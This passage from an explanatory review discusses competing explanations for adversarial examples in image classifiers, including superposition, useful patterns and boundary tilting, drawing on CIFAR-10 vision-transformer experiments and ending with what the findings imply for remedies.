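Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, a common type of image network, on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the output. They tested whether overlaps between class directions predicted an attack's side effects on the scores of uninvolved classes. The correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, but only 0.16 when it had ten. The two-dimensional network classified only 58.7% of images correctly. Overlap between classes at the output therefore seems to explain little about attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. It could matter more when there are many classes, and concepts may also overlap in earlier layers. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial examples.

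### Which explanations can be true together

Most of these explanations answer different questions. The linear argument explains how small changes add up to a large one, and boundary tilting describes the resulting geometry. Neither explains why training gives so much weight to directions in which the data barely vary. Useful patterns, noise in the labels and superposition are three possible reasons, and all three could make the same network fragile. Superposition could also help explain the relabelling experiment, since Gorton and Lewis suggest that the attacks trigger overlapping combinations of concepts that are useful.

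The experiments mainly show that no single cause explains all adversarial examples. Relabelled training shows that they are not all due to overfitting, and Nakkiran's attack shows that they are not all due to useful patterns. Nobody has measured how much each contributes to an ordinary attack. If attacks transfer because networks learn the same patterns, transfer rates give a rough indication. A new network gave between half and four fifths of Nakkiran's PGD examples the same wrong label as the original network did.

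Some theorists argue that for certain kinds of data, every possible decision boundary must pass close to most inputs, so no classifier can be robust. Ilyas and colleagues object that reasonably robust classifiers exist for the standard image collections. The best CIFAR-10 network still labels most images correctly under AutoAttack, so high dimension does not make errors unavoidable near those images for changes of the size tested.

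The remaining disagreements affect which remedies are likely to work. Tanay and Griffin expected stronger regularisation to help if applied in the right way. Stevinson and colleagues found that a stronger penalty on the weights reduced their vision transformers' internal representation from 29 effective dimensions to 6, and raised the correlation between overlaps and attacks from 0.14 to 0.79. That correlation describes the form of the attacks rather than how easily they succeed, so it does not show that the penalty made the networks more fragile. If fragility comes from predictive patterns in the data, a wider network will learn those patterns too. If it comes from crowding concepts into too few dimensions, extra width should help as long as the network doesn't fill it with more concepts. Testing this on a large image classifier would require a way to change superposition without changing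 anything else, which Gorton and Lewis did not have.
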